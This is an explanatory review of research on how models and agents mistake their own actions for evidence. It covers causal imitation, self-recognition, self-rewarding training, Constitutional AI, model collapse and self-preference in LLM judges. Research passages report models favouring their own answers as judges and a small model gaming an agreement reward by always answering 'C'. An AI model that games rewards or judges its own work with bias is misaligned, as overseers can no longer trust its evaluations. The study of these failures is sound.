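These calculations need an explicit model of the hidden fact. A neural network usually just learns to predict the next item in a sequence, so Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train the distinction into it. A trainer draws a task and shows the hidden fact θ to an expert but not to the agent. The agent then receives two kinds of error signal:

- For each observation o, it pays a penalty of −log P(o), which is small if it gave the observation a high probability. This is factual teaching.
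- For each action, it predicts what the expert would do and samples its own action from that prediction. The expert then reveals the action ā that they would have taken, and the agent pays −log P(ā). This is counterfactual teaching, because the expert's action never happens and the round continues from the agent's.

In the box example, an agent trained this way opens box 1 just as often when the prize is in box 2 as when it is in box 1. If it became certain of the prize's location after each choice, it would incur an enormous penalty in half the rounds, so it does best by keeping its probability at 1/2. Ortega and colleagues prove that an agent which minimises both penalties learns to treat its past actions as interventions and its observations as ordinary evidence, if its network is flexible enough. They didn't train a network to test this.

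The method needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and can comment on every situation the agent gets into. Recordings of an expert can't replace this, because once the agent departs from a recording, that recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the agent's action might come from a round with a different hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues left this problem open. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) cites later proofs that models trained on their own interactions can eventually recover the behaviour of an expert with private information, while models trained on recordings tend to rely on confounded features.

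In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) removed most of the error without an expert by retraining a model on the results of its own actions. Their model learned to open a padlock with 15 switches by watching experts who knew the code. Ten digits of the code stayed the same and five changed each time, so the model could learn only the ten fixed digits. It also learned that a padlock opens after the last switch, because it always did for the experts.

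The researchers then let the model play, relabelled its failed attempts as failures, and trained it on these games. This taught the model that it might fail, and a measure of the error in its predictions of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. It still hadn't learned the code, so the share of padlocks it opened hardly changed (from 16.3 to 17.1 percent).

Douglas and colleagues also found a related error, in which a model treats its own action as evidence of how well it will act later. In their card game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with hearts wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with hearts. A model that imitates these winners will therefore usually start with hearts, even though it would always win if it started with diamonds, because it would then choose diamonds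 twice more. Starting with diamonds is rarer among the winners because most random players who did so later chose hearts and lost.

Retraining on its own winning games corrects this gradually. The model starts with a diamond in 1/3 of games before retraining, then in 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5 after successive rounds of ideal retraining. Douglas and colleagues prove that the process converges on a best policy if the model initially has some chance of taking every action. But this retraining depends on knowing which attempts succeeded, which is clear with a padlock or a card game. An assistant trying to find out what a user wants usually has only the user's reaction to go on.

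### An answer that outweighs the objection to it

Suppose a user wants either a brief answer or a detailed one, and an assistant considers the two equally likely. The assistant learned from conversations in which experts knew their clients and, 90 percent of the time, gave the kind of answer the client wanted. It answers briefly, and the user objects. Users sometimes object for reasons other than length, so the probability of an objection is 0.4 if the user wanted a brief answer and 0.6 if they wanted a detailed one.

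The objection has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 for brevity, so the assistant's belief that the user wants brevity should fall from 0.50 to 0.40. If the assistant also counts its own brief answer as evidence, it multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which brings them to 6 to 1 and raises the belief to 0.86.

| | Belief in brevity if its own answers count | Belief in brevity if its own answers are interventions |
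|---|---|---|
| Before answering | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After a brief answer | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After the user objects | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| After a second brief answer and a second objection | 0.97 | 0.31 |

The last row assumes that the experts' second guess would again be right 90 percent of the time, independently of the first. Each round of answering briefly and hearing an objection makes the assistant more confident that the user wants brevity. The objection lowered its belief from 0.90 to 0.86, but to bring the belief below 0.50, the objection would have to be more than nine times as likely from a user who wants detail as from one who wants brevity.

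The assistant's next answer depends on this belief. If it imitates the experts, it will answer briefly again after the first objection with probability 0.79. The probability would be 0.42 if it had treated its first answer as an intervention.

The error grows as the experts become more accurate. If the experts in the training data were right 99 percent of the time, the assistant's belief after one objection would be 0.99. If they had guessed at random, their answers would have revealed nothing about their clients, and counting its own answer as evidence would do no harm. The error also disappears if the user says at the start which kind of answer they want, because then nothing relevant is hidden. The error should therefore matter most when a request is vague and the people who wrote the training text knew more about their readers than the model does.

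### What people arranged and what the robot moved

Other people's past actions can be evidence even if the agent never saw them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that a robot usually starts work where people have already been acting, so the state of the place reflects what they want. If a room is tidy and a fragile vase in it is intact, somebody probably wanted it that way. Designers easily forget to include such preferences in a reward function because the room already satisfies them.

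Shah and colleagues developed an algorithm that infers preferences from this starting state. In a set of simple test environments, it could infer both which side effects to avoid and how people wanted things organised. If r is the people's reward function and s is the state the robot finds, the evidence is

P(s | r) = Σ P(ξ | r),

where the sum runs over every past trajectory ξ that ends in s. The robot has to ask how likely people with different preferences were to leave the place in this condition.

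Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that can reach its goal over a paved path or a carpet. An untrodden carpet suggests that people avoid walking on it, and the evidence is stronger the more often they have crossed the room. Suppose the two routes are equally good, except that people who mind walking on the carpet lose 2 units of reward by doing so. At β = 1, those people take the paved path 88 percent of the time, and people who don't mind take it half the time. After ten crossings, an untrodden carpet is (0.88/0.5)¹⁰, or about 290, times as likely if people mind. If nobody has crossed the room since the carpet was laid, the ratio is 1, so the untrodden carpet is no evidence either way.

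Once the robot starts work, its own actions affect this evidence. If it moves a vase to a shelf, the vase will be there the next morning whatever the owner prefers. A robot that inspects the room each day without recording what it moved will mistake its own arrangement for the owner's, and become more confident each day that vases belong on shelves.

The owner's response to the change is still evidence. Suppose an owner who dislikes the vase on the shelf would move it back within a week with probability 0.5, and one who likes it there would do so with probability 0.05. Moving it back is then 10 times as likely if the owner dislikes the change, and leaving it there is 1.9 times as likely if the owner likes it. Both figures assume that the owner noticed the change. A robot can use this evidence only if it knows which changes it made, and a second robot that arrives later may be unable to find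 out which changes the first one made.

### Whether language models count their own answers

Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined conversation at a fast-food counter, in which an assistant says cheeseburgers are on the menu and the customer corrects it, saying the menu has tacos. The assistant agrees, but goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the text the model is continuing. In the human text it learned from, people who named an author usually knew who the author was, so the model may go on to write as if Maxwell wrote the paper.

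A model would avoid taking its own actions as evidence if it treated each word it wrote as an intervention and each word from the user as an observation. In training, each word would then become two symbols, one for when the model writes it and one for when the user does. For a sequence of three words from a two-word vocabulary, this raises the number of possible histories from 8 to 64. Ordinary training to predict text does not include this distinction, so experiments are needed to find out whether a finished assistant makes it.

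The closest test is *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), in which Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then asked again, either showing the model's first answer or replacing it with "xx". The second prompt also contained advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy, that agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The main results come from Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, which answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 conditions.

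The model changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 percent of the time when it couldn't. The rates should have been the same, because seeing the first answer gave the model no new information about the city. When the advice disagreed with the first answer, the rates were 39.2 and 85.0 percent. With blank advice, the model never changed an answer it could see, and its confidence in that answer was 21 points too high on average.

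Kumaran and colleagues checked whether the model was simply copying the displayed answer. On an easy task, they replaced its correct first answer with a wrong one, and it then gave a different answer 74.5 percent of the time, so it was still using the question. When they told the model that the displayed answer came from a different model of similar size, the effect disappeared, and it changed its answer 33.2 percent of the time with the answer displayed and 31.3 percent without. This is nearly the reverse of what Ortega and colleagues' rule recommends, because the model's own answer had a large effect while another model's answer, which could have been real evidence, had no measurable effect.

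When its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice 2.6 times as strongly as Bayes' rule would justify, and its confidence in that answer ended up 30 points too low. The study therefore doesn't show that such models generally resist correction. When the answer was visible, the two errors largely cancelled out, leaving Gemma's confidence 9 points too high. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. All the questions had factual answers, and no user was expressing a preference. A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), reports that the confidence models express is more closely related to their commitment to an answer than to whether it is right.

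### Whether language models recognise their own text

A model would have to know which words are its own to discount them. People seem to do something similar with their movements. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that the brain sends a copy of each motor command to the sensory system, which would explain why people can't tickle themselves.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of recognition in how certain a model is of the next token. They measured this by entropy,

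H = −Σ p · log p,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and p is the probability the model gives to each. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain and 0.69 if it considers two tokens equally likely. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. But web pages differ from chat answers in many ways besides who wrote them.

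The main experiment therefore used five assistants from different developers (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi), which all answered the same 20 prompts. Each model then read all the answers, and each had its lowest average entropy on its own. This rules out the possibility that one model's text was just easier to predict. Entropy fell further when the text was in the assistant's part of the conversation. The Llama base model, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, had almost the same entropy on its assistant version's answers as on the other models' answers.

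The effect was roughly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey also compared four versions of OLMo-3 32B from successive stages of training.

| Stage of training | Lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text? |
|---|---|
| Base model | Essentially no |
| After training on example answers | Only in the assistant's part of the conversation |
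| After training on preferences between answers | Yes, wherever the text appeared |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Yes, by a wider margin |

The effect appeared before the model had been trained on its own output, since the examples and preferences in the second and third stages didn't come from the version being trained. G. and Lindsey call this surprising and don't have a full explanation.

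A model's own text contains few tokens that it would have considered unlikely, so part of how it recognises that text may simply be familiarity. The researchers found an internal representation of how surprising the latest token was, and when they adjusted it towards less surprise, the entropy of the next prediction fell. Familiarity may also explain why models acting as judges tend to favour their own answers. A model might mistake a user's writing for its own if the style were similar.

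The model also appears to make a more specific check, comparing its answer with a stored plan. When someone asks an assistant to think of a food and describe it, the model often settles on a food before writing the first word. G. and Lindsey started the model's answer with a few words about haggis, then asked it whether somebody else had written them. In the five domains they examined most closely, it gave a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99 that somebody had. They then replaced its stored processing of the prompt with its processing of a prompt that asked about haggis, or about the matching topic in the other domains. The probability fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth. This check didn't depend on the representation of surprise.

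Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to write that word, it usually said the word was an accident. He then repeated the test, this time inserting the model's internal representation of "bread" while it processed the original sentence. The model then said more often that it had meant to write the word, and sometimes invented a reason.

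Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding a representation of a different word didn't have this effect, and neither did adding the representation of "bread" after the forced answer. The models therefore seem to use a record of what they were about to write. Of the models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this ability most strongly, but Lindsey describes it as highly unreliable, and it evidently fails if someone alters the record.

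A model might learn more about a user's wishes if it could distinguish its own words from inserted ones. Suppose a user cuts the assistant's draft to two sentences before continuing the conversation. The shortened text appears under the assistant's name, but the user chose its length, which is evidence that they like brevity. The assistant would miss this evidence if it treated everything under its name as its own action. If it treated all of that text as observation instead, it would mistake drafts that nobody edited for evidence of what the user wants.

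None of these experiments shows that a model which recognises its own text gives it less weight as evidence. The lower entropy, if anything, suggests the opposite, because discounting its own words should have left the model less certain. In the brevity example, an assistant that counts its own brief answer as evidence gives a probability of 0.82 that the next expert answer will be brief (entropy 0.47). If it treats the answer as an intervention, the probability stays at 0.50 (entropy 0.69). But lower entropy doesn't prove self-delusion, because a model that has already planned its answer has good reason to be sure how it will continue.

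A direct test would give a model the same conversation twice, with a brief answer and an objection, and ask what the user wants. The brief answer would come from the model itself in one version and from somebody who knew the user in the other. With the numbers used here, the model's probability that the user wants brief answers should be 0.40 in the first version and 0.86 in the second.

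## Models trained on their own outputs and judgements

When an assistant mistakes its own brief answer for evidence, the mistake normally ends with the conversation. But if developers train the model on its own answers, the effect stays in its parameters. They may do this because a model can write and label answers much faster than people can.

### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model both to write answers and to grade them. They first trained Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the gradings, but the team kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had. Each round of self-training then had four steps:

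1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model grades every answer out of 5 against written criteria, three times, and averages the grades.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades form a comparison, and the model trains on it directly.

The updated model writes and grades the answers for the next round. There were two such rounds, with about 4,000 and 7,000 comparisons.

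| | Human examples only | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench: maths, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other subjects (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| School maths problems solved (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
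| Answer length, relative to the start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

GPT-4 picked the winning answers and judged the MT-Bench answers. Some of the gain may be due to longer answers, which tend to get higher ratings. However, members of the team also preferred the later models when they compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written each answer.

The gains varied by type of request, with none in mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. They expected progress to level off eventually but stopped too early to see whether it did.

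The second row of the table comes closest to testing whether the model learned about people's preferences. Before it saw any grading examples, the model agreed with human rankings 65.1 percent of the time. Training on examples that the team had checked against human rankings added 13.6 percentage points, and two rounds of self-training added 3.0 more. The test had only 541 examples, so part of the 3.0-point gain could be chance. The self-training also didn't rely only on the model's own judgements, because the team used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training in each round.

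*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, identifies the judge as a weak point of this method, because the grades stop improving if the judge stops improving. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, therefore also has the model assess its own grading and trains it on those assessments, though all the judgements still come from the same model.

### Feedback from written principles

An older method bases the model's judgements on principles that people wrote. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless using about ten such principles, without any human labels for which answers were harmful.

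In the first stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a principle, and rewrites it. In one example, the assistant suggests an app for hacking into a neighbour's wifi, notes that this invades the neighbour's privacy, then advises against it. The researchers train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this trained model writes pairs of answers, and a model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. The researchers then train a reward model for reinforcement learning on these choices, as they would on human comparisons.

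Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels for harm. They were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which somewhat favoured the new method because it aimed to avoid evasive answers.

A good deal of human input remained:

- People wrote the principles and a few worked examples.
- Crowdworkers wrote many of the harmful requests.
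- Human comparisons trained the original assistant to be helpful, and the final reward model still used human labels for helpfulness.
- The underlying language model had learned from human text what words such as "toxic" and "illegal" mean.

The principles contain little information. If each is 150 characters long and English carries about one bit per character, ten of them come to 1,500 bits, whereas 10,000 comparisons can carry up to 10,000 bits. The model can still use the principles to judge a very large number of cases, because it already knows how people use the words. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and suggest that a wider group should revise them.

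A label made by a model can therefore pass on what the people who wrote the principles wanted, provided the model interprets the principles correctly. If it misreads "harmful", it will probably make the same mistake in thousands of labels, and comparing those labels with one another won't reveal it.

### What a self-made label can add

Let V stand for what a person values, θ for the model's parameters and Y for a label that the model computes. The person may have influenced θ through the training data, but once θ and the request are fixed, Y depends only on random sampling. For any two hypotheses V₁ and V₂ about the person,

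P(Y | θ, V₁) / P(Y | θ, V₂) = 1.

The label is therefore no evidence about the person beyond what the parameters already hold. Information theorists call the general version of this limit the data-processing inequality:

I(V; Y) ≤ I(V; θ),

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A developer who can't read the parameters may still learn something from the label. Requests written by real users can also bring in new information, but in Yuan and colleagues' experiment a model wrote the requests.

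The limit matters when developers mix human and model labels. Suppose a model assigns a 30 percent probability to a user preferring short answers, and 300 of the 1,000 labels it generates favour short answers. The user then makes ten real choices and picks the short answer nine times. If training counts all 1,010 labels equally, only 31 percent favour short answers. But the model's 1,000 labels all repeat one prior belief, so they should count once, as odds of 3 to 7. With the numbers from the first worked example (β = 1 and a difference of 2), the user's ten choices then raise the odds to almost 4 million to 1 in favour of short answers.

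Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the benefit of training on self-made labels comes from computation, even if the labels add no information. Someone who can't factor 8,633 in their head can still check that 89 × 97 is right. The number already determines its factors, so finding them adds no information, but it takes work and the result is useful. Similarly, finding a language model's most probable answer can be extremely hard, while calculating the probability of a given answer is easy.

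They use the name "sharpening" for training that shifts a model π towards the answers it scores highest itself. In the simplest version, the score is the logarithm of the answer's probability. If c is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, the best new model is

π_new(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(log π(y | x) / c) = π(y | x)^(1 + 1/c).

At c = 1, this squares every probability and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose 60 percent of users want short answers and the model gives short answers 60 percent of the time, without knowing who wants which. One round of sharpening raises the share of short answers to 69 percent, and three rounds, each starting from the latest model, raise it to 96 percent without any feedback from users.

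This raises the share of users who get the kind of answer they want from 52 to 59 percent, but users who want long answers now get them 4 percent of the time instead of 40. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines forgetting as any change in a model's predictions caused by training on its own samples, and here the model has lost most of its information about what the minority wants. Sharpening does less damage of this kind in mathematics, where everyone wants the same correct answer.

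### Where judging is easier than answering

Researchers have to compare a model's grades of its own work with answers that the model didn't supply to find out whether self-grading draws on unused knowledge or only repeats the model's opinion. Huang and colleagues had seven models write up to 50 answers to each problem in six sets of tasks. For each problem, they kept the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. This often beat the standard method of picking the most probable token at each step. For one model, they also found that correct answers to mathematics problems tended to be more probable than wrong ones. These models evidently held some knowledge that their ordinary answers didn't show.

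Training on the best samples works only if they include a good answer. If the model writes a good answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, 50 attempts have about a 5 percent chance of including one. Huang and colleagues prove that this kind of training depends on the original model being likely enough to produce good answers, and that reinforcement learning can partly avoid this requirement by deliberately exploring.

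The judge also has to recognise the good answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Models that solved more problems were also better judges. But when the best performer, Qwen2.5-72B, was wrong and the other model was right, it still preferred its own answer 86 percent of the time in mathematics and 73 percent in general knowledge.

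The model chose its own answer 86 percent of the time when that answer was wrong, so its vote for itself carries almost no information about which answer is correct. Even if it always chose its own answer when that answer was correct, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.86 = 1.16. In mathematics pairs with exactly one correct answer, the model was right 97 percent of the time when it chose its own, but mainly because its own answer was usually the correct one. Judging these pairs was not much easier for the model than solving the problems.

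With a cruder self-reward, a model can learn to ignore the question altogether. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes a small model that answered 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter and earned a reward when its repeated answers to a question agreed. A model that always answers "C" earns the full reward, and without a large enough bonus for variety, the trained model mostly settled on the same letter for every question. In some of the tests, undoing this collapse took a larger bonus than preventing it. Agreement is useful evidence when it results from separate attempts to solve a problem, but a model rewarded for agreement itself can agree more easily without trying to solve the problem.

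### Whether model judges favour their own text

Chen and colleagues' results fit a wider suspicion that language models are biased when they judge their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked three models to choose between their own summaries of news articles and summaries by other models or people. They averaged each model's confidence in its own summary over both orders of presentation, so 0.5 would mean no preference. GPT-4 scored 0.91 on one set of articles and 0.71 on the other. GPT-3.5 scored 0.43 and 0.58, and the smallest model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, scored about 0.51 on both.

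The team suspected that the models preferred their own summaries because they recognised them. After they trained GPT-3.5 on 500 articles to recognise its own summaries, its recognition score on the second set rose from 0.54 to 0.90, and its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.58 to 0.90. They also labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 to 0.32 on the second set, but only from 0.94 to 0.89 on the first.

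Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for quality, and GPT-4 may simply have written better summaries. They reply that when two models judged the same pairs, their preferences for themselves added up to more than 1, so in some pairs each model preferred its own summary. The two summaries can't each be better than the other by the same standard, but the models may have applied different standards. Each would then favour its own summaries even without recognising them.

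Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer another explanation. A judge that couldn't answer a question well may also be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, and will then often pick a bad answer, whoever wrote it. To test this, they took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one, replaced it with a similarly poor answer from another model, and asked the judge again. The table shows the average probability that the judge gave to the worse answer.

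| Judge and task | Its own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first set of summaries | 49% | 67% | −18 points |
| GPT-4, second set of summaries | 47% | 70% | −23 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54% | 34% | +20 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65% | 42% | +23 points |

Over more than 37,000 comparisons, only about a tenth of the self-preference measured by the older method exceeded the control. The self-preference that remained was concentrated in certain models, often large ones, while GPT-4's apparent bias reversed. Some samples were small, such as the 20 problems used for the Qwen figure in mathematics. For the summaries, another language model decided which answer was worse.

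Other recent studies also disagree about whether LLM judges favor their own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after controlling for quality, although the judges differed considerably. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than the other judges did, by between 0.3 and 2.9 places. The result depended on the measure, as one judge gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them but still ranked them above 94 percent of the competition. Developers probably have to test each judge on the task they want it to perform.

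Using a different model as the judge may not remove the bias, either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour answers from their own model family and from models that behave similarly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that answer style and the judge's training data both affect self-preference. Chen and colleagues report that judges were less likely to prefer their own wrong answers when they reasoned at length before the verdict, but Roytburg and colleagues found that this helped some models and made others worse.

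In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the model wrote both answers in each comparison, so a preference for its own text over other people's couldn't have affected the result. A preference for familiar text still could, because it would favour the more typical answer and so have much the same effect as sharpening.

### How retraining loses variety

A model can lose information through retraining even if no judge prefers one answer to another. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this effect, which they called model collapse, in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) explains one way it happens. Generated text tends to leave out the rarest content of the original data, so a model trained on that text loses this content, and the next model's training data lacks it.

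The simplest case is a normal distribution, the bell curve. Suppose a "model" consists of a mean and a variance v. In each round, it produces n samples, and the next model takes its mean and variance from them. A sample's average lies closer to its own points than the true mean does, so the fitted variance comes out slightly too small:

E[v_next] = (1 − 1/n) · v.

With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1 percent a round. After 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of the original. Over the same rounds, the mean typically drifts by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. The final distribution therefore implies more certainty than the first, though its centre is probably wrong.

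The median run keeps only about 13 percent of the original variance, which is below the average because a few runs that keep a large variance pull the average up. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance would correct the average loss, but the median would still fall to about 36 percent. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) likewise finds that the standard deviation falls to zero over roughly n rounds, where n is the number of samples in each round. It also finds that the time a model takes to forget a word is approximately proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

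Rare preferences can be lost in the same way. If one user in 100 needs answers in simple language, and a model generates 100 conversations by sampling users at random at that rate, there is a 37 percent chance that none includes such a user. Those conversations would then contain no examples of this need, and if a model were trained only on them, later rounds couldn't restore what was missing.

All this assumes that each round's samples replace the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, argues that developers can avoid collapse by adding the generated data to the original data instead. In a variant of the bell-curve example, 50 of the 100 points in every round come from a fixed set of original data and the other 50 are new samples. The expected variance then settles at about 97 percent of the true value, however many rounds follow. Reusing the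 original data limits the model's drift, but it doesn't give the model any new information.

### When people choose what survives

People often select from generated data before the next model trains on them. For instance, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and one public dataset contains only those that users chose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) work out what happens when a model trains repeatedly on data selected this way, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They assume that users choose among K outputs according to the Boltzmann model, with the same reward function r for everybody.

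When K is large, each round multiplies the probability of an output by exp(r) and rescales. After t rounds, the model is

p_t(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x)),

which is what reinforcement learning from human feedback would produce with a penalty of strength 1/t for leaving the original model. Nobody has to fit a reward model, and the next model never sees the rejected outputs. Unlike a self-made label, each pick brings in information from outside the model. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected value of exp(r) rises in every round by an amount that depends on how much exp(r) still varies between outputs. In the end only the outputs with the highest reward survive.

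Real users don't share one reward function. Suppose again that 60 percent of users want short answers and 40 percent want long ones, that each user's reward is 2 higher for the kind they prefer, and that β = 1. The model starts by producing equal numbers of short and long answers, and shows each user two at random. When users see one of each, they pick the short one 58 percent of the time. If each new model trains only on the picked answers, short answers make up 83 percent of the output after 10 rounds and 96 percent after 20. Every pick was evidence of what a user wanted, but the model still ends up as one-sided as the one that sharpened itself without any users.

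Mixing in original data also limits this narrowing. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if each round combines original data with the selected outputs, the model stays within a bounded distance of the ideal one and its expected reward still ends up higher than at the start. In the example, if half of each round's data comes from the original, evenly split answers, the share of short answers settles at 54 percent. Long answers remain, but the model has also learned less from its users, 60 percent of whom wanted short ones. It could serve both groups better if it recorded who made each choice.

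The outcome also depends on who chooses. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports an experiment with small pictures in ten categories, in which aeroplanes had the highest reward. Ordinary selection made the model produce more and more aeroplanes. The researchers then simulated hostile users who picked images to steer the model away from what others wanted. Mixing in real pictures brought the output closer to the original data, but a limited number did not protect the model from the hostile picks.
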